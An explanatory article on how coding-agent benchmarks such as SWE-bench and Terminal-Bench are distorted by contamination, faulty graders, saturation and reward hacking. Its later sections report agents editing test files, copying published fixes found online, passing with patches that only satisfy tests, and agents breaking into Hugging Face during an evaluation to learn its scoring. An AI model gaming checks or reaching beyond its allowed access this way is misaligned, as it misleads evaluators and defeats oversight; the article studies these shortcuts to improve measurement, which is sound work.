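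In another test, the models had to continue the code leading up to each place that the gold patch changes, without the issue text. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6 per cent of the tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7 per cent. Some of these matches could be good guesses, since many fixes in Verified are only a line or two long. The researchers didn't run this test on newer tasks for comparison.

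The researchers did run a comparison when they deleted whole functions and asked the models to rewrite them. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9 per cent of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's versions matched the real solution, compared with only 18.2 per cent on newer issues from the same repositories.

### How many points is exposure worth?

One way to measure the advantage is to disguise the code. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, changed the appearance of the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do. They reworded the issues, reordered functions within files and rewrote code near the bug. They also renamed files, functions and classes consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation layer converted the agent's commands back to the original names, and the usual hidden tests graded the result.

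| Model | Original (%) | Disguised (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash (open) | 72.8 | 66.8 | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 36.2 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 35.6 | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7 | 42.3 | −14.4 |

The Gemini figure probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark, because the team tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage. Rewording the issue did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points. The new names lowered scores the most. DeepSeek kept most of its score by taking more actions, an average of 100 per task instead of 46. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

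The disguise may have lowered scores by making the code harder to read, rather than by preventing models from using memory. `QuerySet` tells a programmer roughly what the class does, while `LedgerSuite` is misleading. Chen and colleagues checked this on 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model's score stayed at 17.27 per cent. This is some evidence against the readability explanation, but that score represents only 19 solved tasks. A loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, which chance could hide, and the team checked only one model.

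*What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The model had to pick the faulty file for each of 300 SWE-bench issues from candidates supplied by a search program. It chose correctly 62.3 per cent of the time with the original file paths and 42.0 per cent with disguised ones. The same objection applies, because a path such as "auth/validators.py" is a clue even to someone who has never seen the project.

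Wu and colleagues sorted the unaltered tasks by how likely a model was to have seen them. Their method first checks whether the model has trained on a repository. It shows the model the start of a snippet that recurs in that repository but hardly anywhere else, and checks whether the model produces the rare word that should come next. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training data cutoff. If so, the task counts as contaminated.

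Wu and colleagues tested the method on StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, whose training data is public, so they could check which material the models had seen. The method separated exposed from unexposed material well, scoring around 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Outsiders can't check its results this way for Kimi, GLM or the current Qwen models, because their makers publish the weights but not the training data.

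For most of the leading agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in October 2025, only 174 of the 500 tasks counted as clean. The top agent, TRAE, solved 78.8 per cent of all tasks and 74.7 per cent of the clean ones. The tenth, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 70.4 per cent of all tasks and 62.1 per cent of the clean ones.

Even these modest drops are partly due to the clean set being harder. Tasks that take a person one to four hours make up 14 per cent of the clean set but only 8 per cent of the benchmark. If the clean set had the same mix of task lengths as the full benchmark, TRAE would lose about 1 point instead of 4, and OpenHands about 5 instead of 8. Wu and colleagues emphasise that scores on the one-to-four-hour tasks fell by more than a fifth, but TRAE passed 9 out of 25, only about 2 fewer than at its usual rate.

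However, a task counts as "clean" in this study if its fix has disappeared from the project's latest code. The original pull request and the benchmark are still online, so a model may have seen the answer anyway, and the true effect could be larger. The relative drop also shrank from 42.5 per cent for models from 2023 to 5.2 per cent for those from 2025. Newer models may generalise better, as Wu and colleagues believe, or they may have seen more of the supposedly clean tasks.

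### Tasks that are newer than the model

The most direct remedy is to use bugs that nobody had fixed when the model was trained. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automatic system that keeps collecting new GitHub issues. Its leaderboard compares the date of each issue with the release date of each model and marks the results that contamination could have affected. Every model runs five times in the same simple harness. The team tested several open models on both SWE-bench Verified and issues from March and April 2025, with these pass rates in per cent:

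| Open model | SWE-bench Verified | New issues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 9.3 |

The DeepSeek scores nearly halve on the new tasks, but this could be because those tasks are lower in quality. Human reviewers had removed vague and unfair tasks from Verified, and GPT-4o scored about twice as high there as on the original SWE-bench. SWE-rebench uses a language model to rate task quality, and the model's ratings of test fairness matched those of human reviewers only 67 per cent of the time. The team acknowledges that some tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

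Comparing the two DeepSeek versions avoids this problem, since both were tested on the same tasks. The newer version gained 4.5 points on Verified and nothing on the new issues. This is only weak evidence that it improved on the benchmark alone, because variation between runs could hide a gain of nearly 3 points on the new issues, which would be in proportion to the gain on Verified.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced a similar benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.25 per cent of them, compared with 43.2 per cent of Verified under the same settings. Again, difficulty could account for much of the gap. The agent solved 48 per cent of the tasks whose fix changes fewer than five lines in a single file, but less than 10 per cent of those whose fix spans three or more files or over a hundred lines.

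It scored 22.96 per cent on tasks from repositories that were also in SWE-bench and 18.89 per cent on tasks from other repositories, even though the other repositories are smaller and simpler. The team suspects that agents have become too well adapted to the SWE-bench repositories. But the first group has only 216 tasks, so the difference has a margin of error of about 6 points and could be due to chance.

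The issues date from January 2024 to April 2025, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the model could have been trained on many of the early fixes but few or none of the latest ones. The agent's success rate showed no clear trend from the early issues to the late ones, which suggests that merely having a fix somewhere in the training data did not help much. Repeated exposure to a famous benchmark may matter more than a single pass over a project's code.

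A bug from April 2025 could be in the training data of a model trained in 2026, so the organisers have to keep replacing tasks, and scores from different months come from different tests. Open weights make it easier to rule this out. A model's parameters are fixed once someone has downloaded it, so an issue from the following month can't be in its training data, whereas a company can update the weights of a hosted model without changing its name. The agent could still find the fix online during the test, which is a separate problem for the grader.

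### Private code and canary strings

SWE-bench Pro also guards against contamination by using private code from startups. Deng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7 per cent on the public set to 17.8 on the private one, and GPT-5 from 23.1 to 14.9. The usual formula gives each difference a margin of error of a little over 5 points, so GPT-5's drop is probably real, while Claude's could be due to chance.

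Even a real drop may not come from memorization. A startup's code may be less thoroughly documented and follow more unusual conventions than the code in a well-kept open-source project, and the two sets contain entirely different tasks. Within the public set alone, pass rates vary greatly between repositories.

Other published scores show a much larger gap than this. Scale AI's current leaderboard gives Claude Sonnet 4 a public score of 42.7 per cent, while Deng and colleagues list it at 9.1 per cent on the private set. These scores may not be comparable, because the newer public runs allowed up to 250 turns without a cost limit, and the private scores seem to date from earlier tests that stopped at 50 turns.

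Deng and colleagues' table of private results contains no open models, even though open models suit this kind of test particularly well. Testers can run them on their own machines, so the private code never passes through another company's servers.

The public set's copyleft licences do little to keep its tasks out of training data once the tasks are popular. Mehta and colleagues, for example, openly trained their Qwen model on all the tasks for research. According to OpenAI, the best score on the set rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Better models and harnesses must explain a good part of that rise, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much exposure to the tasks contributed. Results on the similar tasks that Scale AI keeps private could help, but the company doesn't plan to put them on its public leaderboards.

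Benchmark authors can also add a canary string, a unique random sequence of characters, to every file they publish. Model developers can then search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data evidently included at least one of the files. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind, along with password protection for published tasks, but gives no figures on how well either works. Filtering by canary misses any text without the string, such as the original bug report and fix on GitHub or a blog post that quotes the solution. It also depends on every developer choosing to filter, which outsiders can't check when a model's training data is unpublished.

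### Unfamiliar programming languages

Another approach is to choose languages in which there is little code to memorise. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on four languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. A Brainfuck program uses only eight punctuation marks, which move a pointer and change numbers. A Befunge-98 program runs in two dimensions across a grid. The agents got 80 short problems in each language, such as sorting a list. They could run their code as often as they liked and had three chances to pass six hidden tests. Models solve nearly all of these problems in an ordinary language.

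| Agent | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Average of the four languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 78.2 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | 76.8 | 11.3 |

On Verified, the open model Kimi K2.5 was within 3 points of the best agent, but in the unfamiliar languages it came last by a wide margin. The drop suggests that Kimi's Verified score came from memory, but the evidence isn't strong, because the second test also rewards a particular technique. The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code for them, which is called metaprogramming. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed, then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed.

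When the researchers banned the technique, Opus fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a small library of Python helpers taken mainly from Opus's work, it rose from 12 to 64. A written description of the same strategy didn't help Sonnet. So the test largely measures whether an agent can invent and build the right tool. That skill is valuable, and SWE-bench Verified evidently doesn't reveal it, but an agent that lacks it could still have fixed its Django bugs without having seen the answers. Two smaller closed models also did badly, so the weakness isn't limited to open models.

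DeepSWE's newly written tasks are a more ordinary test. GLM-5.2 nearly tied GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trailed it by 21 points on DeepSWE in Moonshot's figures. This could be because GLM-5.2 had seen many of the Terminal-Bench tasks in training, or because it is weaker at building large features. Telling these explanations apart would require a memory probe of GLM-5.2 on the Terminal-Bench tasks, which anyone with enough hardware could run because the model's weights are public.

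## Do the automatic graders tell right work from wrong?

A memorised fix helps a model most when the hidden tests require something the task doesn't specify. Such tests can reject a correct solution, which lowers the score. Graders can also inflate scores by accepting wrong solutions.

Both could happen with the calendar bug. Suppose the library's maintainers put their fix in a new function called `last_valid_day`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. An agent that fixes the bug without creating a function of that name fails. If the tests instead check only April, an agent that adds a special rule for April passes, although events on the 31st still vanish in June, September and November.

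### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI found a case of the naming problem in SWE-bench Verified. A user of pylint, a program that checks Python code, filed an issue asking for its diagram tool to show the type hints in the code. The maintainers' fix included a new function, `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import but the issue doesn't mention. If a solution shows the type hints correctly without a function of that name, the tests crash before checking anything.

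Another task comes from a pull request to the mathematics library sympy, which fixed three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The tests cover all three faults, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

Both examples come from OpenAI's February 2026 audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the pylint task. In 18.8 per cent, they checked for behaviour missing from the description, as in the sympy task. The remaining flawed tasks, 5.1 per cent of the total, had various other problems.

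OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, about 16 per cent of the 500. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so better programming could have raised it only slightly.

Expert review is expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to automate the search for overly strict tests. They asked two language models to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the task but haven't seen the tests. A task is overspecified if a reasonable, correct fix by one of these developers could fail the tests. They flagged a task only if both models agreed. In one flagged task, Django's date selector crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test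 accepts only the text "0-0-0" as the result, but the issue doesn't specify what the result should be.

The two models flagged 23 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On tasks already known to be overspecified or sound, they caught 89 per cent of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones. The sound tasks were unusually clear cases, each solved by at least nine in ten of the top agents, so the error rate on ordinary tasks may be higher.

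The top 30 submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the rest. To check whether strict tests were responsible, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61 per cent passed, which would add 7 to 12 points to each submission's score. But when they forced Claude to loosen tests that neither model had flagged, 29 per cent of the failed patches also passed. So some of the 61 per cent are probably wrong fixes that the looser tests let through.

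Strict tests also affect training. SWE-Gym is an open set of 2,438 tasks for training coding agents. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers had Claude and GPT agents write alternative fixes that follow the task but differ from the gold patch in one detail. In 810 confirmed cases, the tests rejected alternatives from both agents. A model trained on such tasks gets no reward for a good fix unless the fix also happens to match the maintainers' choices. The researchers tried to repair the tasks by adding the missing requirements to the descriptions, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed a new audit.

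*Multi-step SWE* uses a different safeguard. It lets the agent run public checks to confirm that it has understood the instructions, but scores the agent on separate, mostly hidden test cases.

### How models pass broken tasks

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents then investigated these tasks in their own software environments, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 per cent of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so there may be more broken tasks among them.

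OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro because of these results but did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't use the audit to recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

The best model scored 80.3 per cent on these 731 tasks, so it failed 19.7 per cent. Even if every task it failed was broken, it must have passed some broken ones as well:

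- By the agents' count, 27.4 − 19.7 = 7.7 per cent.
- By the engineers' count, 34.1 − 19.7 = 14.4 per cent.

So out of every 100 tasks, the model passed at least 8 to 14 that the reviewers judged broken. The number is higher if the model also failed some sound tasks.

Weak tests explain part of this, because an incomplete fix can pass them. The agents named weak tests as the main problem in 4.1 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4 per cent. Subtracting these figures leaves about 4 or 5 tasks in every 100 that the model passed despite some other defect, such as a strict test or a missing requirement. This estimate is rough because the engineers often reported several defects in the same task.

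A model can pass a strict test by guessing what the maintainers chose. Aggarwal and Hu give four examples of tasks whose tests require a detail the issue leaves open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message. Nearly all the top agents passed these tasks, so they evidently tend to make the same choices as the maintainers.

A model may also have memorised the detail, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with an unmentioned Django parameter. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a warning on its Pro score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Loosening strict tests should reduce the advantage of having seen the answer.

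### Wrong fixes that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so the grader can miss anything a patch breaks elsewhere in the project. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full test suite on the passing patches of three agents. On average, 7.8 per cent of the patches failed, and the agents' scores fell by 4.5 points.

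A project's own tests also miss errors. The researchers therefore had a language model write new tests to find differences between an agent's patch and the gold patch, and it found differences for 29.6 per cent of the passing patches. One of these patches was for a bug in sympy that, under a certain setting, blocked the creation of an ordinary point with an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent switched off the check under that setting, so sympy would also accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

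A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be right. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 such patches and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. Counting only clear errors, they estimate that wrong patches had raised the agents' scores by about 6 points. If every patch that behaved differently were wrong, the increase would be about 17 points. These estimates don't measure whether the project's maintainers would want to merge the correct patches.

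Faults in the grading script can also let wrong patches through. The script reads test results from a log, and when Django printed a test's name and result on separate lines, the script recorded a description of the test as its name. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found errors of this kind in the test records of 54 per cent of Verified tasks, and 79 wrong patches had passed because of them. They also had GPT-4o write extra tests and reviewed every disagreement with the gold patch by hand, which exposed 92 wrong patches across 26 tasks. Their corrections changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions but lowered the top score by only 1.4 points.

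In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect with more aggressive tests. Their system writes plausible but wrong fixes, then writes tests to catch them. The new tests rejected a fifth of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents on Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and the agent dropped to fifth place. The system found weak tests about as often in a sample of 150 Pro tasks, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests.

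Some of the new tests may be too strict. In the team's main example, the issue is a request for Django to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The gold patch also converts the password to text. A new test uses a password that isn't text, and 25 agent patches fail because they lack the conversion. The issue, at least in the team's summary, doesn't mention such passwords, so a competent developer might also have left the conversion out.

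Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise the top scores on Verified by 7 to 12 points, while the SWE-ABS tests lower them by about 15 on average. Both teams rely on language models to judge which details matter, so adding the two corrections together wouldn't give a true score. But because errors in opposite directions can partly cancel out, an agent's total could be about right even if many of its individual results are wrong.

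Benchmarks with tasks written from scratch have faulty graders too. *Veritas* (2026) tested official graders with deliberately corrupted outputs and found that the graders for 6 of Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks accepted a defective output. Another grader in the audit checks a list of genes but doesn't penalise wrong entries, so an agent loses nothing by listing too many. The researchers went looking for these loopholes, so the audit doesn't show how often agents benefit from them in practice.

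People may find overly strict graders more often than lenient ones because a surprising failure prompts them to check the grader, while a wrong answer that passes looks like any other success. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects that a team found in its own graders, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work. The team had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

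### When the grader is a stopwatch

Some benchmarks ask an agent to make a program faster, and the grader measures how long the program takes to run, which can depend on the computer. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the official solutions to 740 such tasks three times on each of four types of cloud computer. They counted how many solutions met the rules of the benchmark they came from in all 12 runs.

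| Benchmark | Tasks | Official solution valid in all 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 |
| GSO | 102 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 11 |

In SWE-Perf, the median official solution cut the running time by only 0.03 per cent. With an effect that small, random variation can determine whether a solution counts as an improvement. The solutions in the other two benchmarks typically cut the running time by more than half.

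The scoring rule also matters. GSO counts the tasks on which the agent's code is correct and at least as fast as the official solution. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speedup on each task by the official speedup to get a ratio *r*, and then takes a harmonic mean over its *N* tasks:

*N* / Σ(1/max(*r*, 0.001))

A task on which the agent matches the official solution adds 1 to the sum, but a very bad result can add as much as 1,000. For the eight submissions on both leaderboards, the ten worst tasks made up 59 to 83 per cent of the sum. GPT-5 came second of the eight on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. The two leaderboards ranked 9 of the 28 pairs of submissions differently. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's rule to the SWE-fficiency results, that number fell to 6, so the scoring rule caused some of the differences.

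### Looking up the answer and fooling the grader

An agent can also pass without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking. For example, it might disable the check that exposes a bug, or find the solution during the test (run-time lookup), perhaps in a newer version of the project online.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past evaluation records for such shortcuts in late 2025, and people confirmed each successful case. It found few on most benchmarks. In one run through 498 Verified tasks, OpenAI's o3 solved two by reading newer versions of the code. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini passed five with patches that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have worked as real fixes. On Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, GPT-5 found solutions online for three puzzles and o3 for one. A private version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software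 flaws, was more vulnerable. Several models produced the required effect on the target server without using the intended flaw.

Unsuccessful attempts at shortcuts were much more common. Every model guessed at the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and no guess was right. On Verified, all five models edited test files in at least one task, but this didn't raise their scores because the grader restores the files before running them. CAISI found no successful shortcuts by open models on Verified or Cybench, though its search tool may have missed some.

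Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 trajectories from 15 agent benchmarks with a method called HackDetect. A judge model looks for evidence that the benchmark left a shortcut open, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. The method also counts cases where a faulty grader credits an agent that wasn't trying to cheat. On 53 hand-labelled trajectories, HackDetect found 29 of 38 cases of copying from a source and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions.

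The researchers measure the effect of a shortcut as a gap:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

Here *S*(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and *S*(intended) the score without it. In WildClawBench, an empty submission got full marks, so *G* = 1 − 0 = 1. In the five cases where the researchers had a fair comparison, *G* ranged from 0.45 to 1. The effect on a whole benchmark also depends on how many runs use the shortcut. If 5 per cent of runs do, and *G* is 1 for each, the benchmark score rises by 5 points.

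HackDetect found shortcuts in 67 per cent of the runs on Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the source paper and copied its solution. The open Kimi K2.6 and the closed GPT-5.5 did so about equally often. The rate was also 67 per cent on AutoLab, but 9.5 per cent on FrontierSWE and 4.5 per cent on DeepSWE. It was 22 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 8 per cent on Terminal-Bench, but the researchers had picked those runs because they looked suspicious, so these two figures are poor estimates of the rate across each benchmark.

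The researchers found no shortcuts in runs from five sets of tasks. One set was MLS-Bench Lite, a machine-learning benchmark, with 139 runs. The other four were the researchers' own internal suites, so outsiders can't easily check those results.

### Shortcuts by open models

The most direct evidence about open models comes from an NVIDIA paper, *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested three open models on DeepSWE and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks from existing projects in nine programming languages. They removed later versions of the code from the containers and ran each task three times in mini-SWE-agent. Some runs had network access and others didn't. In half of the setups, they also told the agent to work out its own solution rather than look for an existing one or rely on one it remembered.

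The table shows results for the runs with network access, in per cent. A run counts as solved with a shortcut if the shortcut yielded useful information and the final code passed the tests.

| Benchmark and model | Score, usual instructions | Score, told to work independently | Solved with a shortcut, usual instructions | Solved with a shortcut, told to work independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6 | 73.4 | 35.7 | 2.9 |
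| Multilingual: GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 75.3 | 63.9 | 2.9 |
| Multilingual: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSWE: DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5 | 44.5 | 7.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSWE: GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.5 | 59.9 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSWE: Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 62.2 | 59.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |

On Multilingual, Qwen passed using a shortcut in 72 per cent of all runs, but its score fell by only 13 points when it had to work independently, so it could evidently have solved most of those tasks without one. The shortcuts still distorted the comparison between models, because Qwen led DeepSeek by 9 points under the usual instructions and by 3.5 when both had to work independently.

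Cutting off the network had a similar effect on the Multilingual scores, which fell by 9 to 13 points. The models still attempted a shortcut in 59 to 91 per cent of runs. Without a network, they can look for leftover files or write down a solution from memory.

DeepSWE was much less affected because its newly written tasks have no published fix to find. The models tried shortcuts in more than half of the runs but rarely gained anything. DeepSWE normally runs without network access, and in that setting GLM and Qwen solved none of the tasks with a shortcut. GLM's 5.6-point drop in the table is probably due to chance, because without the network it scored slightly higher when it had to work independently.

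These rates are far higher than CAISI's. The models are newer, and Ludwig and colleagues use a broader definition that includes writing code from memory. Their judges, the same three models that took the test, decided by majority vote and were less strict than a human check of every case. In a sample of Qwen's runs, people agreed with the judges on 82 per cent of the successes. The change in scores doesn't depend on the judges, so it is better evidence that shortcuts matter on Multilingual.

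Anyone testing an open model can easily add the same instruction, but Ludwig and colleagues recommend strict isolation because an instruction works only if the model follows it. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, apparently in most cases to learn how the evaluation was scored, according to METR's investigation.

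## What does a score mean once the best models all come near the top?

Grading errors and shortcuts matter most when the leading models have nearly equal scores, because a few wrongly graded tasks can determine which model comes first. On popular coding benchmarks, the leading models now reach nearly equal scores within months.

### When is a benchmark saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when its best models score so close together that chance could explain the differences. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. The usual sign is that the leaders' confidence intervals overlap. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 ± 2.2 per cent and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1 ± 2.0 per cent.

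Overlapping margins of error are only a rough sign that the gap between two scores is due to chance. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, Fable 5 scored 44.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3, each with a margin of 3.8 points for variation between runs. The two ranges overlap slightly, but the margin on the difference between the scores is about 5.4 points, so the 7.2-point gap is probably not due to chance alone.

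Leading models can also be tied well below 100 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro first in late November 2026 with 67.2 per cent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1. Kimi's lead over third place is about two tasks out of 66, and each score has a sampling margin of more than 11 points, so the three are statistically tied. A better model could still pull clearly ahead, because the top score leaves about a third of the tasks unsolved.

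Near 100 per cent, there is no room to pull ahead. Suppose one agent solves every task and another misses *k* of them. If the two were equally good, each task on which they differ would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the chance that all *k* favour the same agent is

2 × (1/2)^*k*

This falls below 5 per cent only when *k* reaches 6. An agent therefore has to miss at least six tasks before one run of each agent shows that it is worse than a perfect one. Six tasks are 1.2 per cent of a 500-task benchmark, but 9 per cent of a 66-task one and 15 per cent of a 39-task one.

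### How quickly it happens

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months before OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, about one percentage point a month. According to OpenAI, the best score on the public set of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, about seven points a month. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had moved its public dashboard to Pro to get a clearer view of advanced coding ability. OpenAI had also recommended Pro, but withdrew its recommendation after five months.

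The Pro figure is more recent, from July 2026. Newer models have probably passed 80.9 on Verified. In Liu and Han's harness tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1 per cent of 391 Verified tasks, though they had left out the benchmark's 45 hardest.

New benchmarks don't stay hard for long. When the Terminal-Bench team launched a version for scientific research in August 2026, the best agent solved 30.0 per cent of its 70 tasks. By October, GPT-6 Astra had solved 68.1 per cent.

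### Why a flat curve can mislead

When scores stop rising, the models may have reached the limit of their ability, or the tasks they still fail may be impossible. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many impossible tasks, and an earlier version of Terminal-Bench had the same problem.

The testing company Vals AI stopped running Terminal-Bench 2.0 on new models because it considered the benchmark saturated. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* shows a best score of only 73.2 per cent in June 2026. A month earlier, the Terminal-Bench team had released version 2.1, which repaired 28 tasks, with help from Snorkel AI and others. Nine of those tasks had depended on outside software or data that had changed since the benchmark came out. Eight had set resource limits too low for at least one valid approach. The instructions for another specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for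 Spark SQL.

These repairs raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 12.1 points without any change to the model, and each task was now solved by at least one agent. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* gives a top score of 91.4 per cent, for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. The plateau at 73 per cent was therefore not the limit of what models could do on these tasks.

A harder test built from the tasks that models fail will include broken tasks too. For Harbor-Index, the Terminal-Bench team started with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 that leading agents solved in no more than a third of their runs. An automatic audit cut these to 307. Human reviewers still rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one benchmark, GAIA2, the software never triggered the events the agent was supposed to respond to, so every run timed out.

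### Six versions of Terminal-Bench

The usual response to saturation is a harder test. As Ganhotra describes it, developers adopt a fixed benchmark, scores climb towards the ceiling, and a newer benchmark replaces it. Terminal-Bench has gone through this cycle several times in eighteen months. The scores below come from different testers and harnesses.

| Version | Released | Tasks | What changed | A leading score |
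|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release | 43.2%, May 2025 |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder set of tasks | 73.2%, June 2026 |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired | 91.4%, autumn 2026 |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks | 34.4%, at launch |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, others repaired, more time | 67.2%, November 2026 |
| 4.1 | By November 2026 | 66 | Same tasks, new graders | |

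The first version of Terminal-Bench was useful because it was hard. Merrill and Shaw (2025), two of its creators, pointed out that its 43.2 per cent was the lowest score on the Claude 4 model card, when scores on other benchmarks were nearing the maximum. By version 2.1, the leading entries were within a few points of one another, and the team gave this as a reason for writing version 3.0.

Since then the Terminal-Bench team has tried to replace individual tasks instead of waiting for the whole test to become too easy. It counts a task as saturated when every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it five times out of five. Only two of the 74 tasks met this condition in August. The team removed them, along with two tasks that models refused to do, two whose solutions had become public, and two with unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

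### What replacement does to old scores

The harder versions spread the models' scores further apart. The next table shows each model's pass rate, in per cent, on three versions.

| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 33.8 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 21.1 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3 | 17.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
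| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6 | 14.6 | 12.4 |

The highest and lowest scores among the six models were within 9 points of each other on version 2.1, but 20 points apart on version 3.0 and 32 on version 4.0. No formula converts a score on one version into a score on another. Between 3.0 and 4.0, Fable 5 gained almost 11 points and Sonnet 5 lost 2. Grok 4.5 lost 5, but it was also run in a different harness.

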